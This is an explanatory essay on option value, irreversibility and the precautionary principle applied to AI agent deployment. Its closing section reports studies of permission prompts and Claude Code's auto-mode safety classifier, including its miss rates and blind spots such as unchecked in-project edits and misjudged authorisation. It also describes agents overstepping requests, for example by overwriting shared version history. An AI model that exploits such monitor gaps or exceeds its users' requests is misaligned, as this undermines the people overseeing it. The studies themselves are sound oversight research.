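Quasi-option value is still useful as a correction. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a tax on development that would lead someone who ignores future information to make the right choice. A manager who forgot that she could learn would value waiting at 1.2 and deploying at 3.2, so she would deploy. A tax of 4.8 would reduce the value of deploying to −1.6, so she would wait.

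They also accept their critic's point that adding quasi-option value to an analysis that already allows for later decisions would count it twice. This partly answers whether irreversibility deserves extra caution. It does if the organisation's estimate of expected loss treats the choice as now or never, as most quick estimates probably do. If the estimate already includes the option to wait and learn, any extra penalty for irreversibility needs another justification.

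### How much a project must be worth

In practice, information rarely arrives all at once. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied a firm that can invest at any time while the prospects keep changing. In the version that Pindyck explains, the firm can pay a fixed cost *I*, which it can never recover, for a project currently worth *V*. The firm knows *V* today, but future values drift and fluctuate at random, and the further ahead it looks, the less certain they are. It should invest once *V* reaches a threshold *V\**:

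$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}\,I, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

Here *r* is the risk-free interest rate and *σ* is the volatility of the project's value, measured as the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. *δ* is the yearly cost of waiting as a share of the project's value, such as the income the firm forgoes by not having the project yet. If waiting has any cost, *β* is greater than 1, so the threshold is above *I*.

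The formula follows from two conditions. Before the firm invests, its opportunity is worth *aV* to the power *β*, where *a* is a constant. At the threshold, this must equal the profit from investing, *V\** − *I*. The two must also rise at the same rate there, so one more pound of project value adds one pound to each. Otherwise the firm could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. Together, these conditions give *V\** = *β*(*V\** − *I*), which rearranges into the formula.

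Pindyck sets both *r* and *δ* at 4% and *σ* at 20% in his illustration. Then *β* is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Suppose a project costs £10,000 and is worth £15,000. Investing now would make £5,000, but the opportunity to invest is worth £5,625, so the firm should wait until the project's value reaches £20,000. McDonald and Siegel likewise found in simulations that, for reasonable assumptions, it is optimal to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

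The threshold depends a great deal on those assumptions. If volatility rises to 30%, the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost. If volatility stays at 20% but the yearly cost of waiting doubles to 8%, the threshold drops to about 1.4 times the cost.

An organisation can't simply apply the figure of twice the cost to AI. The formula assumes that the firm knows the project's current value and can never recover any of the cost. Pindyck also notes that when no traded asset moves with the project's value, no theory determines the correct discount rate without further assumptions about the decision-maker's preferences. No market sets a price on a shop's AI customer service agent. Two general points probably still apply to AI: greater uncertainty is a reason to demand better prospects before an irreversible change, and greater losses from delay are a reason to accept worse ones.

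### When reversal is possible but costly

In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, Abel and Eberly (1996) studied investments that are neither free to reverse nor irreversible. In their model, a firm buys equipment at one price and can sell it only at a lower one. The difference between the two prices is the cost of undoing the purchase.

The firm should buy equipment if the revenue from one more unit would be above an upper limit, sell if it would be below a lower limit, and do nothing in between. When the buying and selling prices are equal, the limits coincide and the firm adjusts to every change in conditions. As the gap between the prices widens, so does the range in which the firm should do nothing.

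Abel and Eberly found that even a small gap has a large effect, putting the two limits closer to where they would be if reversal were impossible than if it were free. In the shop example, by contrast, each extra £1,000 of undo-cost lowers the value of deploying by £400, until undoing is no longer worthwhile. The difference probably arises because the shop faces only one possible reversal, while Abel and Eberly's firm faces endless fluctuations and would pay the gap repeatedly if it reacted to all of them.

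For a decision that an organisation could make and reverse many times, such as switching between two suppliers' models, even a modest switching cost may therefore be a reason to wait a little. Going from free to slightly costly reversal could matter more than going from there to irreversibility. However, Abel and Eberly's result is about when a firm should act, and is little help in judging how much harm a mistake would do. Leaking a customer list is far worse than spending a day switching back to an old supplier, so the result isn't a reason to give both the same level of review.

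### Models of AI releases

Since 2024, several economists have applied similar reasoning to AI. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's 2024 paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies* models a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time. They conclude that use should spread slowly at first, then faster if what the society learns is reassuring. In their model, a more productive technology may even need to be adopted more slowly, if the damage it might do grows with its productivity.

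*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that chooses how far to scale up a technology over time and can never scale it back. The firm learns both by doing, because operating at a larger scale reveals benefits and dangers, and by waiting, because some effects become clear with time. Learning by doing risks scaling up something harmful, while waiting delays the gains.

The firm in their model also gets more of the benefits, or bears less of the harm, than society does. In the shop example, if customers bore two thirds of the £12,000 loss, deploying irreversibly would be worth 6.4 to the shop, compared with 6 for waiting. The shop would then deploy, even though waiting is better for the shop and its customers combined.

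Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit as a remedy. At each date, a regulator caps how far the firm can scale up, and she revises the cap as she learns more. She sets it at the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself with only her own information. The firm can stay below the cap without penalty.

Their first theorem is that no other policy of taxes or caps gives society a better worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how its interests differ from society's. If the firm knew no more than she did, the best she could do would be to steer the technology herself, and the cap would achieve the same result. A firm that knows more may stay below the cap. Since it is keener than society to scale up, any news bad enough to hold it back is an even stronger reason for society to go slowly, so the regulator never loses by letting the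 firm slow down.

The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. The adaptive speed limit is then the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may alter its behaviour to influence the new ones.

A company could apply the same approach to its own teams. A manager might cap the number of orders an agent handles each week and raise the cap as evidence arrives, while leaving the team that built the agent free to go more slowly. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can reverse an increase in scale, and the company can always give orders back to its employees. The case for a cap is therefore weaker where the agent is easy to roll back and its mistakes are easy to correct. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should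 be, who should set them, and how to enforce them.

In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) models releases from the developer's point of view. A firm's technical and reputational position changes at random, and only the firm can see it. The firm can reset its position with a patch, such as a fine-tune or a price change, or with a pivot, such as a new base model. Pivots cost more and are harder to reverse. The firm also controls how often it publishes results on performance and safety.

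Buhai proves that, if controlling publishing is cheap enough, the firm should follow a "release ladder", in which it patches when its position falls to one trigger, pivots when it rises to another, and otherwise changes nothing. He also finds that debt doesn't affect the timing of patches that are easy to reverse, but can distort the timing of pivots up to a limit. Because pivots in his model are more expensive as well as less reversible, the ladder doesn't show how much of the difference in timing is due to reversibility.

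The model also predicts that firms briefly stop publishing results just before a major release. If so, outsiders' information about safety would be most out of date when an independent check might be most useful.

All three models of AI are purely theoretical, though Buhai suggests how researchers could test his predictions using release notes and published evaluations. The older theory has some empirical support. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares decisions to add capacity at Canadian copper mines with the trigger price implied by the theory, and finds that the theory explains both the size and the timing of the investments well. But copper has a quoted price, which makes the value of waiting much easier to estimate for a copper mine than for an AI agent.

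### Learning only from use

The shop example assumed that the manager would learn about the agent while she waited. If she can learn only by using it, waiting is worth just 1.2, so even an irreversible deployment, worth 3.2, is better. A. Myrick Freeman, and separately J. R. Miller and F. Lad, raised this objection to Arrow and Fisher in 1984.

Fisher and Hanemann accept that this kind of information strengthens the case for some development. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore site has enough oil. But Fisher and Hanemann argue that people often learn about environmental costs from separate research. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Tests on old orders could similarly provide information about an AI agent without deploying it, although they can't show how customers will react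 to the agent.

Fisher and Hanemann also point out that the right amount of development depends on how quickly it produces information. Suppose the shop gives the agent 5% of its orders, and this is enough to reveal whether the agent is good or bad. The shop earns 0.1 at once, risks a loss of 0.6 instead of 12, and can still gain the full 10 if the result is good. This plan is worth

$$0.1 + 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 5.86$$

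The pilot is worth nearly as much as waiting was when waiting provided information. A pilot can therefore preserve most of the option value, as long as it can only damage its own small share of the orders.

A small trial can miss rare problems. If the agent makes a disastrous mistake in one order out of 10,000, a trial of 500 orders has about a 95% chance of missing it. A large trial that ends quickly could also miss problems. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only after a technology has been in use for long enough.

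Projects with uncertain costs pose a similar problem. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck distinguishes uncertainty about the prices of labour and materials, which doesn't depend on what the firm does, from uncertainty about how much work a project will take, which the firm resolves only by doing the work. A shop that doesn't know how long it will take to connect an agent to its order system won't find out by waiting. It could start the work without giving the agent access to real orders, and learn about the cost before taking most of the risk.

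### Rivals who don't wait

A firm that waits may lose potential customers to a competitor. Pindyck accepts that this is sometimes a good reason to invest quickly, for example when a market is large enough for only one firm. In his formula, competitors' expansion can be part of *δ*, the yearly cost of waiting, and a higher *δ* lowers the threshold for investing.

In the shop example, suppose that waiting risks losing the whole opportunity to a rival, while deploying now secures it. Waiting is then worth 6 multiplied by the chance that the opportunity survives, and irreversible deployment is worth 3.2. With these numbers, competition justifies deploying now only if the chance of losing the opportunity by waiting is above about 47%.

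This calculation also overstates the case for rushing, because a rival that arrives later could reduce the gains of a shop that has already deployed. The manager may also learn from a rival's mistakes without paying for them, for example if another shop's agent sends sofas to the wrong addresses for a month.

A third choice for a shop under pressure from rivals is to make the deployment cheaper to undo. If keeping enough trained staff to take over the orders again reduced *U* from 12 to 3, deploying now would be worth 6.8 before the cost of keeping them. Even without rivals, the shop could then spend up to 0.8 on keeping those staff and do at least as well as by waiting.

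### Opportunities to stop that nobody takes

The ability to undo a change is only worth something if people use it. Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal made a version of this argument in their 2004 paper *What Is Not a Real Option*. The holder of a financial option can decide whether to use it by looking at the share price. A manager whose project is going badly can often change the project instead, by trying a different technology or looking for other customers. Because there is always something else to try, the firm has trouble establishing that the project has failed and may keep funding it. Adner and Levinthal therefore doubt that real-options reasoning suits projects whose goals can keep shifting.

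AI agents seem especially prone to this because they are so easy to change. If the shop's agent makes too many mistakes with orders, staff can rewrite its instructions, switch to a newer model or move it to a different task. Any of these might work, so stopping may never be clearly right. If the shop would never stop using the agent, deploying now is worth 3.2 rather than 8 − 0.4*U*, however low the undo-cost is.

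One remedy is to decide in advance what would count as failure. The manager could write down that the agent will stop handling orders if more than 2% of deliveries go wrong in any month, and give the decision to someone who didn't choose the agent. However, a strict rule will sometimes end a project that one more change would have saved.

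## Precaution and irreversible environmental harm

Option value justifies an extra penalty for permanent changes only if the estimate of expected loss omits the chance to wait and learn. Environmental policy offers a broader case for caution. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed in 1992. Under this principle, a government facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

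This version of the precautionary principle is milder than its reputation suggests. It stops a government from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but the government can still reject a measure that costs too much. The "or" in "serious or irreversible" is odd because, read literally, it covers permanent damage even if the damage is trivial.

### Weak and strong versions

Principle 15 is a weak version of the precautionary principle, in which uncertainty about a harm is no excuse for ignoring it. Strong versions require action whenever serious harm is possible, or forbid an activity that might cause it until someone shows that the activity is safe. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, came close to a strong version by stating that activities should not proceed where people don't fully understand their potential adverse effects.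 *The Paralyzing Principle*, an article from the Cato Institute, describes a continuum from versions that no reasonable person could reject to versions that would transform regulation.

Under the weak version, the manager of the furniture shop couldn't dismiss the worry that her agent might reveal customers' addresses just because nobody had proved that it would. She would still weigh the risk against the cost of a safeguard. Under the strong version, she couldn't switch the agent on until someone had proved it safe, which nobody can currently do for a language model.

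Turner and Hartzell, in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, argue that every version of the principle is vague. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists redundancy and irrationality among the main charges against such principles. The redundancy charge is a greater threat to weak versions, which may only repeat what a careful cost-benefit analysis would already recommend.

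In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires a federal agency to publish an assessment before it builds, for example, a road through a wilderness. The assessment must cover any irreversible commitment of resources, but the agency may go ahead even if it finds serious harm. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, discusses a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, on agencies that skip this step. Breyer thought courts should often halt their projects, because administrators are reluctant to tear down something they have nearly finished. An assessment published halfway through construction probably won't change the agency's decision.

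### What "irreversible" means

Scientists who write about irreversible change often don't define it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, analysed 91 articles that made substantial use of the idea and found that 74.7% gave no definition. Some articles used "irreversible" categorically, for a final change such as extinction. Others used it relative to a timescale, so a change could be irreversible within a human lifetime but reversible over ten thousand years.

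Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. In thermodynamics, almost everything that happens is irreversible, including a cup of tea going cold. In medicine, damage is irreversible if the patient won't recover, which presupposes some idea of health. In economics, spending is irreversible if the spender can't get the money back. The thermodynamic sense doesn't help rank decisions, because nearly all of them would rank the same. Sunstein likewise points out that even an afternoon of tennis is irreversible, because time runs only one way.

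Sunstein proposes two narrower conceptions of irreversibility for environmental policy. In the economic conception, an irreversible loss removes an option, and it is worth paying a premium to keep that option while people learn more. In the ethical conception, a loss is irreversible because nothing else can make up for it. Sunstein doesn't mean that such things are infinitely valuable. Parents take some precautions for their children and decline others, but they don't think of a child as equivalent to a sum of money.

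Extinction is irreversible in both ways. People lose the option of studying or using the species, and they lose something that has no substitute. Sunstein thinks option value leaves out most of what troubles people about extinction, since someone who never expects to see a tiger may still mind very much if tigers die out.

Felling a forest could rank almost anywhere on the scale. The owner of a spruce plantation can replant it and have much the same timber in a few decades. But replanting the Korup forest in Cameroon, which is about 60 million years old, would not bring back the same forest. To judge how hard the felling is to undo, someone first has to establish what people valued about the forest.

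Sunstein uses the loss of a wisdom tooth as an example of a trivial permanent change. Hardly anyone wants to keep the option of having the tooth, and it isn't precious in any other way. He concludes that a permanent change deserves special precautions only if it is also for the worse and fairly large. Ranking AI deployment decisions by how hard they are to undo leads to the same conclusion, as long as the ranking accounts for how much any permanent loss matters.

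A change can also be reversible for one party and irreversible for another. In *Irreversible Social Change*, Pols and Romijn (2013) define a change as irreversible for a party when its effects are likely to last for that party's lifetime, the party cannot undo them, and the change destroys something the party has reason to think irreplaceable or creates something it has reason to think has no equivalent. When Tanzania's government leased land to foreign investors for 99 years, the change may have been reversible for the country but not for the farmers who had worked the land. Similarly, if the furniture shop leaks a customer's address, it can settle the matter by apologising and paying her, but she might have to move house to get her privacy back.

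Pols and Romijn also distinguish substitution from compensation, using an example from another philosopher. A loaf of bread may compensate someone for losing a glass of water, but it won't quench their thirst. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy was enough. This is a problem for anyone who has to estimate the cost of compensation on a customer's behalf.

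### Where the irreversibility effect fails

The economic conception depends on the irreversibility effect, the claim that the prospect of learning more is a reason to keep choices open. Sunstein quotes three conditions for it from a 2001 paper by Anthony Fisher: future costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink with time, and at least one alternative must be irreversible. Under these conditions, the reversible alternative has extra value.

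The argument also relies on four premises that are easy to overlook:

1. Holding back doesn't involve an irreversible loss of its own.
2. Bad news could make people wish they had done less.
3. The information is more useful to someone who has held back.
4. People's attitudes to risk don't reverse the result.

Economists have found cases in which each of these fails.

Prevention usually costs money that nobody can recover, as Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 and Robert Pindyck in 2000. Suppose a town discharges a chemical into a lake, and will learn in a year whether the chemical is harmful. The odds are even. A filter costs £6 million and has no resale value. If the chemical is harmful, the town will want the filter, and the discharge in the meantime will have done permanent damage worth *D* million pounds. Fitting the filter now costs 6. Waiting costs, on average,

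$$0.5 \times (6 + D) + 0.5 \times 0 = 3 + 0.5D$$

The town should therefore fit the filter now only if *D* is more than 6. If it could sell an unneeded filter for £4 million, the average cost of fitting one now would fall to £4 million, and the town should fit it whenever *D* is more than 2. Making a precaution easier to undo strengthens the case for taking it.

For climate change, both the emissions and much of the spending to prevent them are hard to reverse. Fisher thought it unclear in the abstract whether this called for acting sooner or later, and some economists have concluded that it calls for less investment in cutting emissions. Sunstein disagrees because he thinks the likely losses from climate change are large enough to justify the spending. Irreversibility alone doesn't settle the matter, so his argument depends on the size and likelihood of the losses on each side.

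Kolstad also showed that permanent pollution may give no reason for extra restraint today. Suppose that nothing ever leaves the lake, that it holds 20 tonnes of the chemical, and that the town adds 10 tonnes a year. Next year, scientists will announce whether the lake can safely hold 100 tonnes or only 50. Even if the limit is 50, the lake will have room for another 20 tonnes, so the town can discharge less from then on and won't need to remove this year's 10 tonnes. If the lake already held 45 tonnes, this year's discharge would take it past the lower limit, and the possibility of that limit would be a reason to discharge less now.

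In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980), Larry Epstein showed that better information can favour more irreversible investment. Suppose a village could build a reservoir, which it would have to keep either full each year in case of drought or empty in case of flood. The right choice gains the village 10 and the wrong one loses it 10. If it has to guess, it gains nothing on average and shouldn't build. But if it will get a reliable forecast every spring, the reservoir is worth 10 a year, and the village should build at once unless construction is very expensive. It would learn nothing useful by waiting, since each forecast covers only the coming season.

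Epstein's general condition concerns the benefit of committing slightly more now, given what people will later believe. Better information favours more commitment if this benefit is higher on average after clear news than after vague news, as with the reservoir, and less commitment if it is lower.

Attitudes to risk matter too. In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich considered a society that consumes something whose accumulated use may turn out to be harmful. The prospect of learning more has two opposite effects. Society can relax a little now, because it will be able to adjust its behaviour once it knows more. But it may also want to keep something in reserve in case the news is very bad. For a common family of preferences, the wish for a reserve is the stronger effect only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion:

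$$-\frac{u'''(c)}{u''(c)} > 2 \times \left(-\frac{u''(c)}{u'(c)}\right)$$

Here *u(c)* is the satisfaction people get from consuming an amount *c*, and each prime denotes a derivative. The left side is prudence, which measures how much an uncertain future makes people save. The bracket on the right is absolute risk aversion, which measures how much they dislike a gamble.

If satisfaction is the square root of consumption, prudence is three times risk aversion, so the prospect of learning leads to more care now. If satisfaction is −1/*c*, prudence is only one and a half times risk aversion, so the same prospect leads to less care, even though people with these preferences dislike gambles more. The borderline case is satisfaction that rises with the logarithm of consumption, where prudence is exactly twice risk aversion. Many climate models assume at least as much risk aversion as the logarithmic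 case, so the condition for more care may well fail in practice.

An organisation that wants to use the irreversibility effect therefore has to check what it would lose by waiting. Often it would lose little, because a postponed deployment can usually go ahead next month. Climate policy is harder in this respect than most software decisions.

### Risks on both sides

Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle mainly because precautions create risks and losses of their own. A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear power stations, which could also do irreversible harm. Restricting genetically modified crops may protect ecosystems, but poor countries could lose the most from the restrictions. If a strong version of the principle covers every risk, it can forbid all options, including doing nothing. American courts once tended to presume that environmental damage was irreparable,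 and to halt projects for that reason. Even then, they made an exception where halting a project would do irreparable harm, for instance if closing a logging road would stop crews from removing diseased trees before the infection spread. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1987 and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides.

Sunstein adds that flexibility isn't always worth having. People sometimes benefit from binding themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

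The most developed reply to the charge of paralysis is the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's 2006 paper *A Core Precautionary Principle*, which limits the principle to certain situations. Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He would apply it only when three conditions hold: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept. He also considers only realistic outcomes. According to Hopster, writers on the principle all seem to agree that a far-fetched threat doesn't justify precaution.

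This answers the charge reasonably well. If both coal and nuclear power could end badly, Gardiner's rule compares their worst outcomes and doesn't forbid both. But the rule applies to far fewer decisions. The furniture shop can estimate how often its agent gets orders wrong by testing it on past orders, and the savings matter to the shop, so the manager should weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way. The rule fits better if she is considering giving an outside firm's untested agent access to every customer's address for a small discount. She has no idea how likely a leak is, she can easily do without the discount, and the worst outcome could ruin the shop.

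Even the narrow version has critics. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several practices in navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. Martin Peterson had earlier proved that some precise versions of the principle conflict with other decision criteria. Defenders replied that his proofs don't cover cases where probabilities are unknown or values can't be compared, but Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the results to both. An organisation that adopts such a rule for its riskiest changes may have to give up some other principle that seemed sensible.

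### Early warnings and false alarms

How well precaution works in practice depends partly on how often warnings turn out to be right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on hazards to health and the environment. The first, from 2001, covered cases such as asbestos, in which people had been warned and nobody took preventive action. For that volume, the editors also asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. These cases show that delay can be disastrous, but because the editors chose them for that reason, they can't show how often warnings are right.

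In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite mistake, needless regulation. They gathered 88 alleged cases, mostly from a few books and articles by critics. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the risk didn't exist. To decide, they relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national reviews, and on individual studies only if there was no official review.

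| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government had regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

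Hansen and Tickner's count doesn't support their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored. The 88 cases are neither all the precautions that governments have taken nor a random sample of them, so four in 88 isn't the rate at which precaution goes wrong. And if all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be needless regulation, the number of false alarms would rise to 36, or 41%.

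Their definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because evidence that something is harmless is difficult to get. When they wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Cox (2007), responding to an earlier version of the study in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that that version labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The study does establish that many of the best-known stories of needless regulation are weaker than critics made them sound.

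The four false alarms also differed in how easily governments could undo the precaution. In 1977, American regulators required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats didn't seem to apply to people, and the government dropped the label. In 1976, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak among soldiers at one army base. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, the authorities had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal, of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. The government later paid $83 million in compensation.

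One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have kept both options open. The director of the disease control agency and a few colleagues dismissed the idea during a break, because they thought distributing the vaccine would take so long that people might die in the meantime. They may have been right about that, given what they knew, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

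### What delay cost the ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in aerosols and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most aerosols in 1978, but other uses continued. In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs.

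Some of what people learned during those years was falsely reassuring. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984, the year before the Antarctic ozone hole was reported. The chemical models had left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds. The argument from option value assumes that waiting improves decisions on average, but waiting can still make a particular decision worse.

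The CFCs released in those 13 years can stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years. According to a UN-backed assessment in 2022, Antarctic ozone should return to its 1980 level in about 2066. The damage to the ozone layer is therefore irreversible only relative to a human lifetime, but any resulting death from skin cancer is irreversible in the categorical sense.

The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a UN estimate that action from 1987 will avoid 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. These figures compare acting from 1987 with not acting, so they don't measure the harm caused by the 13 years of delay, but they suggest that each further year could have caused a great deal of harm. Acting early would also have been fairly easy to undo, at least for aerosols. If Molina and Rowland had been wrong, manufacturers could have gone back to CFCs and lost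 only the cost of switching twice.

### What copies change

People can copy software exactly, unlike a forest or the ozone layer. An engineer who has a complete copy that the agent couldn't reach can restore the furniture shop's order history or a model's old weights, so few losses inside a well-run computer system are as permanent as an extinction.

Keeping copies is also an unusually good precaution. Storage is cheap and the shop can delete a copy it no longer needs, so the objection that prevention costs money nobody can recover has little force here. The shop shouldn't need proof that its agent will damage the order history before making backups. However, a copy of customer data is one more thing someone could steal.

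Copying has the opposite effect on secrets. Unlike a species, which survives as long as one breeding population does, a secret is lost as soon as one copy reaches someone who will pass it on. Disclosure is therefore the closest equivalent in ordinary software to permanent environmental loss, and the case for precaution applies best to it.

Precaution against irreversible harm applies to AI deployment too, but so does Sunstein's objection, because waiting can also cause disclosures. Suppose a shop's AI agent has been attaching other customers' addresses to its emails, and an engineer has written a fix that she could undo in a minute. While the fix waits for review, the agent may send out more addresses, and nobody can get them back. The manager should let her install the fix at once and review it afterwards.

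## How much review catches

A review's catch rate is the share of harmful changes it stops. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless changes it stops, matters too, because a reviewer who blocked everything would have a perfect catch rate. Suppose the furniture shop's agent makes 1,000 changes in a week, ten of them harmful. A reviewer with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% would stop eight of the harmful changes and about 50 of the harmless ones.

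An approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions reviewers catch. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and suggests that many do so by reflex. That may be true, but if 99% of the commands were safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. Measuring a catch rate requires showing reviewers actions known to be harmful and counting how many they stop.

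### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

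The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. Using both checks on every command would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

The results also fit approval fatigue. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who answered 50 prompts may have differed in other ways, such as working faster.

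With so many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. A bigger concern is whether the testers behaved like ordinary users. They weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so a developer with a real database might read more carefully. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. It didn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in this experiment.

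People do seem to pay attention to some requests. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. A user may reject a safe plan because they don't want the feature, so this isn't a catch rate. But it suggests that the same people who approve commands with little scrutiny will read a request that is in plain language and affects what they get.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode. People who approve actions by hand may be doing different work, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the classifier.

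### What the classifier lets through

Auto mode sends only some actions to its classifier. Without this check, the agent can read and search files, and it can edit files inside the user's project because people can review those edits through version control. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through two stages. In the first, a model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

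Anthropic tested this design in March 2026. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, the quick stage alone raised false alarms 8.5% of the time, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage increased the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier misses a substantial share of such actions, but 52 cases are too few to measure that share precisely. Even with a random sample of this size, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic instead took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out actions whose harm nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch. The false alarm rate is much more precise, but it was measured on the work of one company's employees.

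In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the shared version history. The request doesn't cover that, but it looks enough like permission for the classifier to allow the overwrite.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately vague about how far the agent should go. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because its classifier never checks file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did check, and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

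| Test of auto mode | What it faced | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that went too far | 83% | 0.4%, on 10,000 separate actions |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 94% | As above |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 253 actions following vague requests | 19% | 31.9% of those it checked |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 89% | Not reported |
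| Apollo Research, August | Artificial attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 93% | Not reported |

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload. A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on the cases, so an organisation can't assume that one study's 89% applies to its own agents. The classifier seems good at recognising obviously dangerous commands but much worse at working out what a vague instruction allows.

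Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode wasn't a replacement for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review those changes themselves. But by 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### What the reviewer can see

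The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It isn't given the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain planted instructions. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent the classifier from checking what a script will do when it runs.

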